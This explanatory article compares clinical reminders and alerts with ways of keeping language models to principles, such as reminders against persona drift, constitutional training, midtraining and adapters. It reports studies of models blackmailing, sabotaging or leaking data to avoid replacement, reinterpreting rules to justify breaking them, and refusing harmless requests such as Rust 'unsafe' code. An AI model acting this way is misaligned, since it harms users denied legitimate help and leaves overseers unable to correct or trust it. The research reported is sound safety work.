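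- *Behaviour-specific correction.* A separate model compared the student's latest ratings on each symptom with those at the start, read the recent conversation, and wrote two to four sentences about what to change.

On the fixed schedule, reminders came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the adaptive schedule, they could come after any rating from the second to the sixth, but only if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

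| Reminder | Typical number sent | Average score, first to last rating | Reduction in the later rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Generic, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic, adaptive | 5 | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 4 | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, adaptive | 3 | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

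All five kinds of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages in the last column cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 72% without reminders and by 29% with behaviour-specific corrections. Most of that 29% drop came before the first correction. At the later rate of 0.32 points per rating, only about 1.6 of the 7.7 points lost would have come after the corrections began. An earlier first reminder might have preserved more of the persona, but the study did not test one.

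Leins's group found no evidence that adaptive timing beat the fixed schedule. The difference in drift was 0.11 points per rating in favour of adaptive timing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. Adaptive timing didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the models drifted far enough to trigger them most of the time. It also delays reminders, since the model has to drift before one comes. A different drift threshold might change the result.

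Each reminder's effect was brief. On the fixed schedule, the average score fell by about five points from one rating to the next when no reminder came in between, and barely changed when one did. The five-point drop includes the early decline before any reminders, so it exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern resembles McDonald's trial, in which doctors' improvement seemed to fade once the suggestions stopped. Sending five fixed reminders instead of three made little difference to the final score, which may be because both schedules included a reminder just before the final rating.

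Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the generic reminder, though Leins and colleagues consider this advantage tentative. For the persona with occasional symptoms, the generic reminder had no statistically significant effect. A generic reminder may be able to restore a vivid persona but be too vague to restore a subtle one.

### How far to trust the 87%

The behaviour-specific correction was an exploratory condition. Unlike the other conditions, it used an additional model, the recent conversation and detailed ratings, and the researchers tested it only with adaptive timing. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

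The correcting model also received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. It could raise the score by having the student mention symptoms that had disappeared, even if this made the student less believable. Its target was the student's behaviour at the start of the conversation, so it would have preserved that portrayal even if it was poor. The same four models played the student and served as judges, and no human ratings confirmed the scores.

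Some of the apparent drift may also be ordinary conversation. A student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. A correction that prompts her to bring up another symptom would count as a success whether or not she had actually drifted.

Above all, the experiment studied personas, not ethical principles. A model has to depart from its trained behaviour to play a distracted student, so it can slide back when the instruction's influence fades. Developers already train models to be honest, so an instruction to be honest might need less reinforcement. But long conversations could also push a model away from its training. Leins and colleagues cite research in which added context often made models more inclined to agree with the user, which could make them less honest. The airline's weather rule is probably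 closer to the persona, because a model wouldn't avoid the topic of weather unless instructed to.

### Comparison with the clinical findings

The clinical reviews conflict on whether a prompt works better at the moment of decision. Leins's experiment doesn't settle this for models, because every reminder came immediately before a reply. It tested whether to hold a reminder until the model shows signs of a lapse. The hospital equivalent would be reminding a doctor about vaccines only after she had missed several, which the trials in those reviews were not designed to test. MMMT-IF provides better evidence on placement, and it supports putting instructions close to where the model uses them.

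In Leins's study, the most specific reminder for models worked far better than the others, whereas Kawamoto's review found that more specific recommendations to clinicians made little difference in direct comparisons. These findings are compatible because even an ordinary clinical reminder specifies an action, such as giving a flu vaccine. The generic reminder in Leins's study specified none, so the models had more to gain from detail.

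Unlike most guideline prompts, the behaviour-specific correction also responded to the recipient's own recent performance. The nearest equivalents in medicine are audit and feedback, which accompanied larger gains in the review by Tsang's group, and the coaching that Penda gave its clinicians. The clinical and model evidence both suggest that this kind of feedback helps, but none of these results isolates its effect.

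The airline could test these explanations with a fairly small experiment. It could run the same long conversations with a reminder before every fifth reply and vary only what the reminder says: a general instruction to follow the system prompt, the full text of the weather rule, or a correction based on the model's latest replies. It should also include conversations in which the model has done nothing wrong, to see whether an unnecessary correction makes it refuse to give a passenger her gate number.

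## What can training do that prompting cannot?

A principle that a model learned in training can affect every reply without the developer having to keep sending reminders. The medical counterpart of training is teaching clinicians in advance, through courses or feedback on their past work, so that they need no message when they make a decision.

### Teaching clinicians instead of prompting them

Audit and feedback has about the same average effect as on-screen prompts. *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 Cochrane review of 292 randomised trials by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, found that feedback raised the rate of recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The average for on-screen prompts in Kwan's review was 5.8 points, and the odds ratios are close, at 1.47 for feedback and 1.43 for prompts. The median gain from feedback was only 2.7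 points, and about a quarter of the measured practices did not improve, so some large successes pull up the average.

The evidence on courses and workshops is similar. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* summarises a 2021 review of 215 studies, which concluded that educational meetings are probably better than no strategy and may be better than other ways of changing clinicians' behaviour. A summary of an earlier version of the review, *Do continuing education meetings and workshops improve professional practice and healthcare outcomes?*, describes the typical effect as small to modest and comparable to that of audit and feedback.

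Based on these averages, a hospital has no strong reason to prefer either education or prompts. But the averages come from separate sets of trials, with different clinicians and tasks, so they could hide a real difference.

The evidence on combining training with prompting is mixed. Ivers's group found larger gains when feedback came with more additional measures, and in the review by Tsang's group, decision support with feedback had a higher odds ratio than decision support alone. But in Kwan's review, trials that added education to prompts had slightly smaller gains, and in the earlier summary on meetings, meetings alone did as well as packages that added measures such as reminders. These are mostly comparisons between trials, so to settle the question, researchers would have to randomise similar clinicians to prompts, education, both or neither.

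Feedback seemed to have larger effects when it covered the individual's own practice, compared her with top performers, included an action plan, and involved a respected colleague she already knew. Penda's coaching had several of these features. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects.

The effects of education could also last longer than those of prompts, but there is little evidence on what happens when prompts stop. McDonald's crossover trial suggests that at least part of the benefit ended when the reminders did, while the trial of routine checks in general practices found a lasting effect.

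### How a written policy gets into the weights

Training can change a model far more than a workshop changes a doctor, because a developer can give the model thousands of worked examples and adjust its weights after each batch. Many current methods have a language model write or grade those examples. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a model for both.

1. *Revise.* The model drafts a reply to a provocative request, criticises the draft under one principle chosen at random, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten replies.
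2. *Compare.* The new model writes pairs of replies, and a model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring model, and uses the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and its weights shift towards the ones that score well.

Bell and colleagues point out that this kind of training presents one principle at a time, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a whole set together. Adding principles later can require expensive retraining.

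OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) also trains the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. *Reason with the policy.* A capable model receives a request together with the safety policy for that kind of request. It writes out its reasoning under the policy and then an answer.
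2. *Filter.* Another model scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. *Remove the policy.* The developer deletes the policy from each example and trains a model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.
4. *Reinforce.* Reinforcement learning often follows.

Step 3 is what makes the model remember the policy. If π is the policy, *x* the request, *c* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the examples come from P(*c*, *y* | π, *x*), but training minimises

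loss = −log P(*c*, *y* | *x*)

The reasoning refers to a policy that the request doesn't contain. To predict that reasoning well, the model has to store the policy in its weights and learn which parts apply to which requests. It can then recall the relevant parts without a retrieval program.

A developer would want to know how often the model recalls the right rules, but Pathmanathan and Huang measured how often its final answer was unsafe. The two can differ because a model can cite the wrong rule and still refuse, or cite the right rule and misapply it. The researchers trained six small models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning written by other models of various sizes. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, it often gave a safe one in more than half of eight attempts at the same request. In those cases it seems to have learned to respond safely but not to do so consistently,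 somewhat like McDonald's doctors, who knew what to do but overlooked it. To measure recall directly, a researcher could label each request with the rules that apply and count how often the model's reasoning cites them, much as one would test the matcher in Task-Aligned Retrieval.

### Documents that explain the specification

Examples of good behaviour can be ambiguous. An assistant that recommends cream cheese over Brie might be favouring cheap products, American products, or just cream cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test whether a specification can determine how a model generalises from examples.

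They took two copies of a small Llama model that had finished its initial training on general text. They trained one copy on synthetic documents about a specification that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by loyalty to America. Then they trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had changed what the model learned from the same examples. (Midtraining is the name for this extra stage between the initial training and the later training on conversations.)

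Li's group then tried the method on a safety problem. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The later training included no agent tasks, only ordinary single-turn conversations in which the model followed the specification.

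| Model | Harmful actions, original model | After training on conversations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | After midtraining and training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Part of midtraining's advantage is that it let the researchers reach similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and the type of example. When they used up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining. The specification also covered self-preservation, which the tests measured, so the model had to apply what it learned from discussion to its actions but did not have to generalize to a new subject.

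The group also compared three specifications with the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with detailed subrules about as long as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons further reduced how often the model reinterpreted a rule to justify breaking it. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

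### Reasons and demonstrations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar benefit in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 initially took the harmful option in 22% of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Even so, the rate fell only to 15%.

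The researchers then generated new sets of transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, such as one to think carefully about ethics and transparency, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both the earlier and the new transcripts, but it explained why more often in the new ones. Training on the best of the new sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%. Reaching that rate with scenarios resembling the test had taken about 85 million tokens. The advice data also gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, so the model had probably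 learned more than how to pass one test.

Most of this effect depended on one step in preparing the training data, in which Claude read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote each answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Putting the constitution in a prompt therefore helped a great deal, but during data preparation rather than when the trained model was tested.

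In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

For a model in training, an explanation can indicate which of several lessons to take from an example. The clinical trials didn't test this use of reasons. McDonald's trial of literature citations did find that supporting evidence didn't make doctors follow more reminders, but those doctors probably already agreed with the advice and needed only to remember it.

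### Where trained principles give way

OpenAI has had less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, and another copy on documents in which they behaved badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The documents were stories about AIs and did not explain a specification, so the result doesn't refute Li's, but it shows that the choice of documents matters.

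Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes work on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations worked well, but the team spent many weeks on midtraining without positive results. Early versions could state the desired traits but did not reliably act on them. In another early version, the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" This resembles a clinical alert that appears for patients it doesn't concern, but fixing it requires changing the training data and retraining.

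Small amounts of conflicting data can also undo a trained principle. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and simple profit-seeking led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

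The models also followed rules less reliably when they had read about them but not practised them. Baines's group left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the practice examples. Midtraining raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Compliance with the practised clauses was close to perfect even without midtraining.

Reasons may help less once later training rewards the wrong behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model on a constitution, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The model learned to break them, often while arguing that the rule did not cover the case. Models trained on bare rules behaved much like models trained on rules with reasons, and putting the constitution back in the prompt did not repair the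 behaviour. However, the constitution with the fullest reasons based its rules on honesty and avoiding harm on American interests, so better explanations might have held up better.

### One constitution, trained or prompted

Few experiments compare training with prompting directly. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closest. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, and the researchers trained adapters on them for several small models. They made a second set of adapters from a handbook on careful work that did not cover values. Subtracting the second adapter from the first removed effects of the format and left mostly the effect of the constitution. For comparison, they gave the same models a summary of the constitution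 in the system prompt.

On short inputs, the prompt and the adapters were about equally good at stopping people from extracting harmful help. The researchers then inserted long passages from old books between the system prompt and the request. The prompt's benefit shrank until the model did worse than with no prompt, while the adapters kept working. The dilution account of drift would predict this, since an adapter acts on every token, however far it is from the start.

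The adapters also did better when someone pressed the model over several turns. The constitution adapter raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points over the undefended model, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30, both much more than prompting did. In tests for behaviour such as deception, prompting made no significant difference, while the adapters brought large improvements. In email-agent scenarios like those in Li's study, the constitution summary helped more than a general safety prompt but less than the adapters.

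But training also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, a somewhat larger increase than with prompting, and made the model worse at coding and using tools. The comparison was uneven, because the adapters were trained on 45 million tokens of examples while the prompt contained only a summary. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of a prompt.

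*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models could identify the answer a constitution requires. Qwen3.6-35B chose correctly on 94.2% of 240 questions without the constitution and 98.3% with it, which cut its mistakes from 14 to about four. Models with 3 billion parameters that had trained on the constitution scored about 67%, but the difference in size prevents a fair comparison of training and prompting. Google DeepMind's early versions also showed that a model that knows the right answer may not act on it.

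### Training a model to use principles it has not seen

Bell and colleagues combine training and prompting. Their method, Reflect-Reasoning, trains a model to check its work against whatever principles the prompt contains. A hospital equivalent would be teaching doctors how to apply guidelines without teaching them any particular one.

1. *Learn the format.* The model being trained drafts an answer under 8 to 15 principles, drawn at random from a pool of 125. GPT-4.1 decides whether to keep or revise the draft, and writes a critique and a new version if needed. The model then trains on the results.
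2. *Improve the reasoning.* In reinforcement learning, a judge compares the model's revision with its own draft, and the draft with the reply of the untrained model. The model earns a reward for winning each comparison. Without the comparison of drafts, it could earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then correcting them.

After training, the model drafts, criticises and revises in a single response, without the separate prompts that REFLECT needs. Bell's group trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles not used in training. A judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, with the same system prompt, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. Against the original model with REFLECT-style prompting, the range was 66.8% to 86.9%.

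These win rates are not compliance rates. A win means that one answer fits the principles *better* than another, and both or neither may comply. Suppose two models each break a rule in 10 of 100 conversations, but one always words its replies a little more suitably. It wins every comparison and breaks the rule just as often. Now suppose that one model never breaks the rule, the other breaks it in 10 conversations, and their remaining replies are equally good. If the judge picks at random between equal replies, then

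win rate = (10 + ½ × 90) / 100 = 55%

The better model commits no violations, but its win rate is barely above half. A developer who wants to know how often a model breaks a rule therefore has to count violations separately.

Bell's group found that Reflect-Reasoning significantly reduced violations of the held-out principles compared with system prompting in all five models, and compared with prompted reflection in four. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference from prompted reflection could easily be chance.

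The trained models beat prompted reflection partly because they revised more often. They revised over 90% of their drafts, while the prompted models revised between 21% and 99%. When both revised, the trained models still won 55.0% to 82.9% of comparisons, but for two of the five models the advantage could have been due to chance. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long on average, although length did not seem to explain the wins. In total, the trained models used about 2,150 tokens per question, roughly 60% as many as prompted reflection.

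People broadly agreed with the judge. In a check with 162 paid raters, the majority preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons and the judge did so in 91.3%, so the judge may slightly overstate the trained model's advantage. Results varied more for professional principles from medicine and finance, which did not appear in training. Training's win rate over system prompting ranged from 90.5% for one model in medicine to 51.5%, nearly a tie, for another in finance.

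Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of one model with Constitutional AI. Reflect-Reasoning won about 77% of comparisons with this copy on the held-out principles, whether or not the copy had the principles in its prompt. In finance, adding the principles to the copy's prompt lowered Reflect-Reasoning's win rate from 78.8% to 59.0%, so prompting still helped a good deal in that field, even after training on other principles.

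### How the routes compare

| | Training on the principles | Principles in the prompt | Training to apply principles supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new cases | Can carry over to very different situations, but weak for rules the model has not practised | Depends on how well the model applies the text | Good on unseen principles, uneven in new professions |
| Cost of revision | New data and another training run | An edit to the text | An edit to the text |
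| Auditability | Anyone can read a published document, but not the weights | The exact text is on record, but not its influence | The model also writes a critique, which may not reflect why it answered as it did |
| Persistence | Lasts through a conversation, but later training can undo it | Fades as the conversation grows | Untested in long conversations |
| Local variation | Poor, unless the developer trains a version for each client | Good | Good |

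Training takes more compute up front, but prompting takes extra compute in every conversation. Claude's constitution has more than 35,000 tokens, so Lowet and Kurzeja's 45 million tokens of training text equal about 1,300 readings of it. If producing a token and training on it took ten times as much compute as reading one, training would use less compute than prompting after about 13,000 conversations, which a popular assistant might have within minutes. Providers can reduce the compute a long prompt needs by storing the processed version, but a text of that length still takes up room in the prompt. The calculation is very different for the airline's weather rule, which is one sentence long and applies to one client.

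Publishing the document helps outsiders hold a developer to account, but it doesn't guarantee that the model complies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach, and as a shared internal framework for training and evaluation. *BMMS* (2026) put several models under pressure to break the specification's hard constraints. GPT-5.5 broke them 31.7% of the time, while two models from developers with no part in writing the document broke them 22.0% and 23.2% of the time. Asking the model about its principles is not a sufficient audit either. Baines's group found that a model that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter.

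We lack a direct comparison of training and prompting for the most capable models. In the post that presents Li's results, the baselines are the original models and versions trained on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues report no test of Claude with the constitution in its prompt, so we don't know how much of the fall from 22% to 1% prompting alone could achieve. It might well achieve some of it, because prompts produced the transcripts that worked best in training.

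A fair experiment would take one strong model, with and without training on a constitution, and test each version with and without the full text in the prompt. It would use the same new cases for all four combinations, both at the start of a conversation and after many turns. Comparing the trained model's results with and without the text would show whether it still gains from having the text in its prompt, or whether the 35,000 tokens only crowd out the deployer's own instructions.

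## What happens when the guidance is wrong or conflicts?

Most of the studies so far count it as a success when a doctor or a model follows the guidance. But following a rule is a mistake if the rule is faulty, out of date or unsuited to the case, as it was for the patients whose treatment the hard stop delayed in the warfarin trial.

### Rules that break without anyone noticing

In February 2013, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating the hospital's record software when a reminder to test thyroid function failed to appear for several of his test patients. The reminder was meant for anyone who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid, for a year and had no recent thyroid test. The drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, and nobody had updated the rule.

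Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why the fault went unnoticed for over three years. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still got the reminder. New patients weren't due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced those with the old code.

The researchers looked for other faults and found three. To estimate the size of each, they used daily counts from normal periods to calculate how many alerts to expect, allowing for weekends and gradual growth.

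| Message | Cause of the fault | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | Over three years | 9,774 too few |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental extra conditions about sex and smoking | 850 days | 176,708 too few |
| All reminders | Software upgrade meant only to tidy the code | A few days | 859,182 too many |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | Failure of a separate drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 too many |

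The software upgrade produced reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Doctors quickly reported both faults that caused extra messages. The two that removed messages lasted for years, because a doctor who stops seeing a reminder has little reason to notice. (The figures count messages, and one child could account for several.)

In a survey by Wright's group, 27 of the 29 chief medical information officers who responded had experienced at least one such malfunction, most often after a software upgrade or a change in codes. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so they may not be typical. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) also reports similar faults across different organisations and record systems.

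Some rules are wrong from the start. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues) examined what clinicians typed when they overrode alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. Of 282 rules that had triggered alerts, 75 (27%) were broken or failed to account for important facts in the patient's chart. One warned about low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Correcting it cut the weekly alerts from 977 to 474. Another recommended blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults of this kind, some of which caused false alarms and others missed alerts.

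Aaron's group called a rule broken if it had misfired even once, so the 27% could overstate the problem. But they checked only rules with at least ten comments on their alerts, so they would have missed any rule whose alert never appeared.

A rule can also go out of date while its software works correctly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic about isolating infectious patients. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic.

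Systems built around language models can fail just as quietly. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes one in which a model judged answers and separate code recorded its verdicts, but the code recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model. The airline could have a similar problem if it inserts its weather rule only when a classifier labels a question "weather". If someone renamed the label, the model would no longer receive the rule, and passengers would be unlikely to complain because they had never heard of it.

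### When clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinicians sometimes follow automated advice that they would have rejected on their own, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

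A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

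These scores cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

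Conventional software can mislead doctors too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and another in which erroneous prescribing alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

The timing of advice and the track record of its source may explain why clinicians override about four in five drug interaction alerts yet accept so much bad advice. Most drug alerts are of little use to the doctor, and they arrive after she has chosen a drug. The radiologists got their suggestions before they had decided, from a source that had been right ten times in a row. If so, a hospital that removes its useless alerts may make any wrong ones that remain more dangerous, because doctors will check alerts less.

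A language model is probably closer to the trusting radiologist, because its developer trained it to follow the system prompt and it doesn't remember the many earlier times a rule turned out to be useless.

### Rules applied too widely

Models have already shown this tendency in several experiments. In one, a medical system refused harmless questions because they mentioned a drug. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples. One user asked for code that used "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Some larger models refused, while smaller ones treated the request as harmless. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a synthetic biology curriculum. The researchers attribute this refusal to a separate classifier that guards against biological weapons.

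Both refusals resemble the problem with retrieving rules by similarity, since the requests had only their topic in common with a safety rule. The larger models' mistake suggests that capability alone doesn't prevent a model from applying a rule where it doesn't fit. Zhang's group thinks heavier safety training may have made those models refuse too broadly.

A test that only measures compliance with applicable rules would miss such errors. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) uses a simple word-replacement task and separately measures how well a model carries out its replacement rules and how often it "misfires" on similar words that the rules don't cover. A developer could do the same for principles by pairing each test case with a similar-looking one that the principle doesn't cover.

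There is much less evidence on outdated or mistaken rules. Anthropic's decision to shorten its coding tool's prompt suggests that instructions can stop being useful when a better model arrives, but that was a product decision, not a controlled experiment. Openly harmful rules are a different problem, and Bell and colleagues report that their training method did not seem to weaken models' existing safeguards against them. An outdated rule is harder to recognise because it looks reasonable. To test whether a model notices one, the airline could put an old baggage limit in the system prompt and the current one in the passenger's booking, then count how often the model quotes the old limit, quotes the new one, or points out the conflict.

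### Principles that conflict

Sometimes two principles are each sound, but a model can't satisfy both. Zhang's group generated a very large number of such cases to stress-test developers' specifications.

1. *Pair two values.* The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty".
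2. *Write requests.* A language model wrote a user request that brought the two values into conflict, plus versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained.
3. *Collect replies.* Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.
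4. *Score the replies.* For each value, an automated judge scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

The disagreement on a request is then

*D* = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. The researchers counted disagreement as high when *D* was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so this says little about how often models diverge in ordinary use.

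They then checked whether disagreement points to flaws in a specification. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 read it and judged the five models' replies by majority vote. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models being judged. In the table, a reply fails if the judges found that it broke the specification or that its compliance was unclear.

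| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five replies passed | Some failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different replies all fail, the specification is probably at fault. Under the specification, for instance, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid enabling harm. If a request could serve either research or an attack, the judges can fault a model whether it answers or refuses.

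This is plausible, but five models from one company could also share a weakness, and these requests are hard. At least one reply passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement cases, so outright contradictions seem fairly rare even among requests chosen to expose them. Vague or missing guidance is probably the more common problem.

One gap in the specification appeared when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative, but all the replies passed. The judges had no basis in the specification for preferring the more useful replies.

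The judges also interpreted the same specification differently. A user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged this acceptable because the specification lets a model politely push back, like a conscientious employee. Claude judged it a violation because the specification lets users have their own material transformed.

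On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time. They flagged about 40% of replies, so two judges who flagged replies at random at that rate would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

The judges reached less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Developers can use such disagreements to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example, much as hospitals discover that a guideline is too vague when they try to encode it.

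### Should a model be able to depart from a rule?

Clinicians can override most alerts and give a reason. The best argument for letting a model do something similar is that rules are sometimes wrong. If doctors in Boston had followed every message during the fault in the drug classification service, they would have prescribed a second blood-thinning drug to patients who already took one.

Doctors also have good reasons to wait before following an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, and most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. In one case, a patient noticed that their medication list included a blood pressure drug they had never taken. The doctor replied that she had ordered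 it at the last visit and that there may have been a misunderstanding.

Predictability is one argument for strict compliance. The airline needs to know what its assistant will say to thousands of passengers, some of whom will insist that their case is exceptional. *Hybrid AI Patterns* counts it as a failure pattern when a policy exists only as sentences in a prompt, and recommends turning the policy into rules that a program can apply. This works better for a refund limit than for a principle such as honesty, which is hard to express in code.

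Discretion to override guidance can also become an excuse for ignoring it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% the reason was "physician approved override". Of the few reasons clinicians typed themselves, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". A model would write more fluent reasons, but they might be no more informative. In the experiment where training rewarded a model for breaking its constitution, the model often argued that the rule did not cover the case.

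Whether discretion helps depends on how often the rule is wrong. Suppose that following a rule would be a mistake in a share *q* of cases. A model with discretion departs from the rule in a share *s* of those cases, and also in a share *f* of the cases where it should have complied. If a wrongly followed rule costs *H* and a wrongly broken one costs *C*, discretion is better when

*q* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *C*

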